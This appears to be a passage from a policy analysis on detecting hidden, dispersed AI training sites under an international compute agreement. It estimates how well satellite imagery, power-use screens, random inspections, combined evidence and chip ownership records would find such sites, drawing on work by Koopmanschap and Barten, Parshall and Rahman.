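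Every successful guess in crypto mining enters a public record, so researchers know the world total and can at least estimate how much mining remains in a country after a ban. AI training has no public total, so a verifier that closed 45 training sites would have no comparable way to estimate how many were left.

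## Statistical estimates: would the sites of a dispersed run stand out?

Satellite images would probably not reveal most sites of 1 to 20 MW, and a power test that detected nearly all of them could still flag five uninvolved sites for each hidden one. But a verifier could discover a training run without identifying every site. If 50 hidden sites are among 5,000 candidates, about 300 random inspections have a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one. If inspectors choose randomly among sites flagged by a good power test, 18 visits are enough for the same chance.

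### The smallest site a verifier can find

Published estimates of the smallest detectable site differ by a factor of 400. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit near 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they equate with 10 MW. Parshall puts it at 25 kW for a separately metered site.

The 10 MW figure comes from satellite images, not from power records. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so smaller sites lack the feature that identifies a data center. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

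They expect power records to become less useful at the same sizes. A constant 10 MW load is easy to see, but many ordinary customers draw as much, and far more draw 1 MW. They therefore recommend using power records to complement satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity.

The evidence for the satellite limit is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They warn that their figure depends on this one analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller sites.

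Four misses are too few to show how often the classifier would fail. A classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that gap. On the other hand, the result assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined operator might conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

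Newer chips make the same limit less protective. Satellites detect cooling equipment, and the amount a site needs depends on its heat output, so a 10 MW site looks much the same whichever chips it runs. But the power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents is falling, as the first section showed, so a verifier has to search for smaller sites over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a cluster that needs 10 MW today would need 3.9 MW in two years and 2.4 MW in three.

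Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that sites below the proposed registration thresholds would escape power and heat monitoring. Those sites have at most 16 H100-equivalents, far fewer than a 1 MW site, but the remedies apply to both. Rahman recommends four and rates how well each would work:

| Remedy | Against private operators | Against states |
|---|---|---|
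| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

*The ratings are Rahman's judgments, not measurements.*

The registry works best because dispersed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips and is harder to supply from untracked stock. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Many existing chips lack the firmware for this check and cannot get it later, so for years a registry would have to rely partly on paperwork and inspections.

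### False alarms in a power test

Suppose that 50 hidden sites of 2 MW each are among 5,000 candidates. Together, the hidden sites have the 100 MW needed for a run of Grok 4's size. The number of candidates is in the middle of the range estimated earlier for the number of data centers of 1 to 20 MW worldwide, and close to the estimate of 6,000 American customers with flat loads.

A test catches a share s of the H hidden sites and wrongly flags a share f of the innocent ones. With N candidates in total, the share of flags that are right is

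sH / [sH + f(N − H)].

| | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sites flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Innocent sites flagged | 248 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 48% |

*The test catches 90 percent of hidden sites in both columns.*

Catching all 50 hidden sites would barely improve these shares. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1 percent for nine in ten flags to be correct.

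The 5 percent rate is a planning guess, but Parshall provides some evidence from real buildings. Parshall's simplest screen flags a meter if its monthly energy use rises by at least 20 percent and stays up for six months. Parshall tried it on 804 meters, mostly on campuses, and it flagged 17 (2.1 percent) with no load added. When Parshall added a constant load to each meter's record to simulate a hidden site, the screen caught 74 to 83 percent of the sites that used at least a fifth as much power as their host.

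If those rates held for the 5,000 candidates, about 27 percent of flags would be correct. But the screen works only if the hidden load starts behind an existing meter, and it needs six months of data, so a 100-day run would end before the screen could flag it.

Faster tests are more prone to false alarms. Parshall also tried a standard method for finding regular oscillations on a power line, using 120 hours of recordings from a laboratory's grid that contained no AI training. In theory, the method should raise a false alarm about once in a thousand hours. It raised them in 37 to 110 of the 120 hours, depending on the settings, because the background load changes from hour to hour in ways the theory doesn't account for.

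Setting the threshold from each line's own past readings worked much better. In most of Parshall's tests, false alarms then came close to the target of one a day, though a few tests had 7 to 13 times as many. One false alarm a day might be tolerable at a single suspect site, but the same rate across 5,000 sites would mean 5,000 a day. A verifier would therefore have to wait for a pattern to persist over many days before sending anyone to inspect.

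### Random inspections

Inspectors can also pick sites at random, without any test. If each visit has a chance H/N of reaching a hidden site, the probability that n visits reach at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − H/N)ⁿ.

With 50 hidden sites among 5,000, each visit has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing. The chance that 100 visits all find nothing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site. With 300 visits, that chance rises to 95 percent. The exact chances of detection are slightly higher because inspectors would not visit the same site twice.

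Three hundred inspections over a 100-day run would be three a day, which is few by the standards of ordinary regulation. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 a year, according to Parshall, or roughly 80 a day.

Inspectors might also have much longer than 100 days. Both Parshall and Rahman use a formula from Epoch AI for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

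The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, training software efficiency, and spending on AI. When progress is fast, a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake a long run. At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow progress enough to raise T to 740 days. Spread over that period, 300 inspections would be about 150 a year.

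The number of inspections also depends on how high the chance of discovery needs to be. Parshall applies a rule from the theory of inspections, by which a rational operator cheats only if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty).

If the penalty is as large as the gain, a 50 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter an operator. That takes about 70 inspections. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to reach 90 percent, which takes about 230 inspections. Deterring an operator who expects a decisive military or commercial advantage from the model may require an even higher chance.

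A foreign verifier would probably get far fewer visits. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Eighteen random visits among the 5,000 candidates would have a 17 percent chance of reaching a hidden site.

The power test is very useful here despite its false alarms. Hidden sites make up 1 percent of candidates but would make up 15 percent of the sites flagged at the 5 percent false-positive rate. Visiting 18 flagged sites at random would then give the verifier a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one hidden site. However, the verifier would need power readings it could trust, and these might be harder to secure in a treaty than the visits.

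Inspecting only flagged sites is risky because an operator who knows the test can prepare for it. If power smoothing cut the test's detection rate from 90 to 10 percent, 18 visits to flagged sites would have about a 30 percent chance of success. Smoothing doesn't reduce a site's chance of being visited at random, so a regulator that can make hundreds of inspections should reserve some for sites that no test has flagged.

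### Large and small sites

If an operator splits the same run into smaller sites, there are more sites to hide but also more sites to hide them among. In the EU's data center register, the number of sites above a given size was roughly inversely proportional to that size. If the same is true of the candidates, halving the size of each hidden site doubles both the number of hidden sites and the number of candidates, so hidden sites still make up 1 percent of the candidates.

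| Size of each site | Hidden sites | Candidates of at least that size | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 5 | 500 | 225 |
| 10 MW | 10 | 1,000 | 258 |
| 2 MW | 50 | 5,000 | 290 |
| 1 MW | 100 | 10,000 | 294 |

*A 100 MW run, with inspectors who know roughly what size of site to look for and never visit one twice.*

The number of inspections hardly changes. If inspectors didn't know what size of site to look for, they could make each site's chance of a visit proportional to its power use. The candidates between 1 and 20 MW would together draw about 30,000 MW, so each visit would have a 1 in 300 chance of reaching part of the run, regardless of how large the run's sites are. Inspectors would need about 900 visits for a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one of them.

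Parshall's estimates favor small sites somewhat more. They cover sites hidden behind the meter of a larger business, and assume that the addition would go unnoticed only if the business used at least five times as much power as the hidden site. The United States has about 235,000 possible hosts for a site with 16 H100s, but fewer than a thousand for one with 2,048, which would draw 3.3 MW. These counts exclude data centers and crypto mines because Parshall assumes that a treaty would already have them under inspection.

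Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would require 12 of the large sites or 1,313 of the small ones. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within two years, inspectors would need to make 77 random inspections a year if the operator used large sites and 267 if it used small ones. Using small sites would therefore require about three and a half times as many inspections, but the operator would have to manage over a hundred times as many sites.

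Rahman's memory limit would help inspectors by forcing the operator to use more sites. In Parshall's calculation for a 10²⁶ FLOP run at sites with the equivalent of 16 H100s, the limit raises the number of sites from 131 to 298 and cuts the necessary inspections from 2,649 to 1,172 a year.

Random inspection works badly against small runs. A single 1 MW site can pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. If one such site were hidden among 10,000 candidates, inspectors would have to visit 9,500 for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Even a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, would need only about 13 of Parshall's smallest sites, and finding one of them would take about 24,000 inspections a year. Random inspection is therefore a reasonable defense against a run that competes with the largest models, but not a way to enforce a limit as low as the draft's.

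### After the inspectors arrive

The formula assumes that every hidden site is on the list of candidates and that inspectors recognize one when they see it. If a share c of the hidden sites is on the list, and inspectors recognize a share d of those they visit, the probability becomes

P = 1 − (1 − cdH/N)ⁿ.

If inspectors recognize only half of the hidden sites they visit, the number of inspections needed for a 95 percent chance doubles to about 600. If a fifth of the hidden sites are also missing from the list, perhaps because they generate their own power, the number rises to about 750.

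Parshall makes a similar correction. Some hidden sites would be large enough compared with their hosts to be noticeable, but the simple energy screen would still miss them. Adding their hosts back to the list roughly doubles the number of inspections, and halving the inspectors' success rate doubles it again. For 10²⁶ FLOP at 16-chip sites, that would mean about 10,600 inspections a year, a third of OSHA's total.

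An inspector should be able to recognize the equipment at a 1 to 20 MW site fairly easily. Scher and colleagues describe the racks and cooling in large data centers as extremely obvious to an inspector who gets inside. Under a treaty that requires registration of all large clusters, finding unregistered AI chips would be enough to prove a violation. Under a law that restricts only training, inspectors would also have to show what the chips were doing, and the operator might be able to stop the job before the inspectors reached the machines. In that case, short notice and access to stored logs would matter more than the number of visits.

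Finding one site would also do little to stop the run. On average, 300 random inspections would reach three of the 50 hidden sites and leave 94 percent of the computing power untouched. Rahman points out that newer methods of dispersed training can continue after losing some sites. A raid on one site could therefore warn the operator without doing much damage. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network.

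That requires evidence that leads from one site to the rest. Rahman expects that inspecting a single site could expose the whole operation, but warns that a regulator may be unable to prove the site belongs to a larger run. The best leads would probably be chip serial numbers, leases and invoices. If each site had a separate owner and supplier, inspectors might have to find several sites independently before they saw the connection, and the 95 percent figure would greatly overstate the chance of stopping the run.

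### Combining signs

A verifier rarely has to rely on one test. The likelihood ratio of a sign measures how strongly it points to a hidden site:

likelihood ratio = share of hidden sites with the sign / share of innocent sites with the sign.

If the signs are independent, the verifier can multiply the starting odds that a site is hidden by each sign's ratio. With 50 hidden sites among 5,000 data centers, the starting odds are 50 to 4,950, or 1 to 99. The table uses error rates and counts from earlier sections.

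| Sign | Hidden sites with it | Innocent sites with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the site is hidden, after this sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power test flags the site | 90% | 5% | 18 | 15% |
| Typical rack draws 50 kW or more | 50% | 3% | 17 | 75% |
| No entry in the register | 100% | 65% | 1.5 | 82% |

*The shares of hidden sites are assumptions. The 3 percent comes from Uptime Institute's survey and the 65 percent from the EU register's response rate. The last column is cumulative.*

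Dense racks and a flag from the power test are strong evidence when they occur together. About 30 sites would have both, and about 22 of those would be hidden sites. A missing registration adds little evidence while most honest operators also fail to report. If 95 percent of honest operators reported, the likelihood ratio for a missing registration would rise from 1.5 to 20, higher than the ratio for either of the other two signs.

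The value of a sign also depends on which sites the verifier is comparing. A flat load has a ratio of about 4 among all large electricity customers, because perhaps a quarter of them have flat loads. Among data centers it is a weak sign, since most of them have fairly flat loads.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the signs are independent. The innocent sites most likely to trigger a power test are those that run AI lawfully, which are also the most likely to have dense racks. If half of the 248 false alarms came from sites with dense racks, about 124 innocent sites would have both signs. Rack density would then add no information, and a flagged site with dense racks would still have a 15 percent chance of being a hidden site.

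Satellite images and power records both become less informative as sites get smaller, so a site that escapes one is more likely to escape the other. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two as independent, which may be true for any one building but not across sites of different sizes. Evidence of a different kind, such as a chip purchase that doesn't fit the company's business or a tip from an electrician, should add more than another measurement of electricity use.

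Inspectors can also use signs to clear sites. In the example, a site that the power test does not flag has about a 0.1 percent chance of being hidden, a tenth of the starting chance. That group would contain about 4,700 sites, including five hidden ones. Clearing them all would save a great deal of work, but the five hidden sites could continue unless random inspections also covered the group.

### What site catalogs and chip records leave out

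A verifier could try to account for all existing AI computing and look for what is missing. The best public catalog of sites, Epoch AI's database, has improved quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 15 percent of the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The current estimate is 46 percent.

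Not all of the remaining 54 percent is hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, mostly includes data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and covers the United States better than other countries. Some buildings also have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard design has no visible fans but can house tens of thousands of chips.

The estimate of coverage is too uncertain to reveal a dispersed run. Its 90 percent confidence interval is 30 to 79 percent. Applied to the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten take as the world total, that range spans about 10 million chips. A 100 MW run would need about 77,000 H100s, less than a hundredth of that span.

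Ownership records are more complete than the catalog of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million untraced.

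They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That many would fill about 1,300 H100 sites of 1 MW each, enough for about 13 runs of the size in the example. Ruling out even one such run would require records that account for 99.6 percent of all chips. The limit is therefore useful mainly for excluding a hidden project on the scale of the largest data centers. Sales records with serial numbers would have to become much more complete to exclude a dispersed run.

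Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. A company with a million registered chips could move 77,000 of them to undeclared sites without changing the total in the ownership records. The number of untraced chips is therefore an upper limit on hidden computing only if inspectors also count the chips at the known owners' declared sites. The 15.7 million traced chips are probably spread across far fewer companies than the untraced ones, so counting them would be a large but well-defined task.
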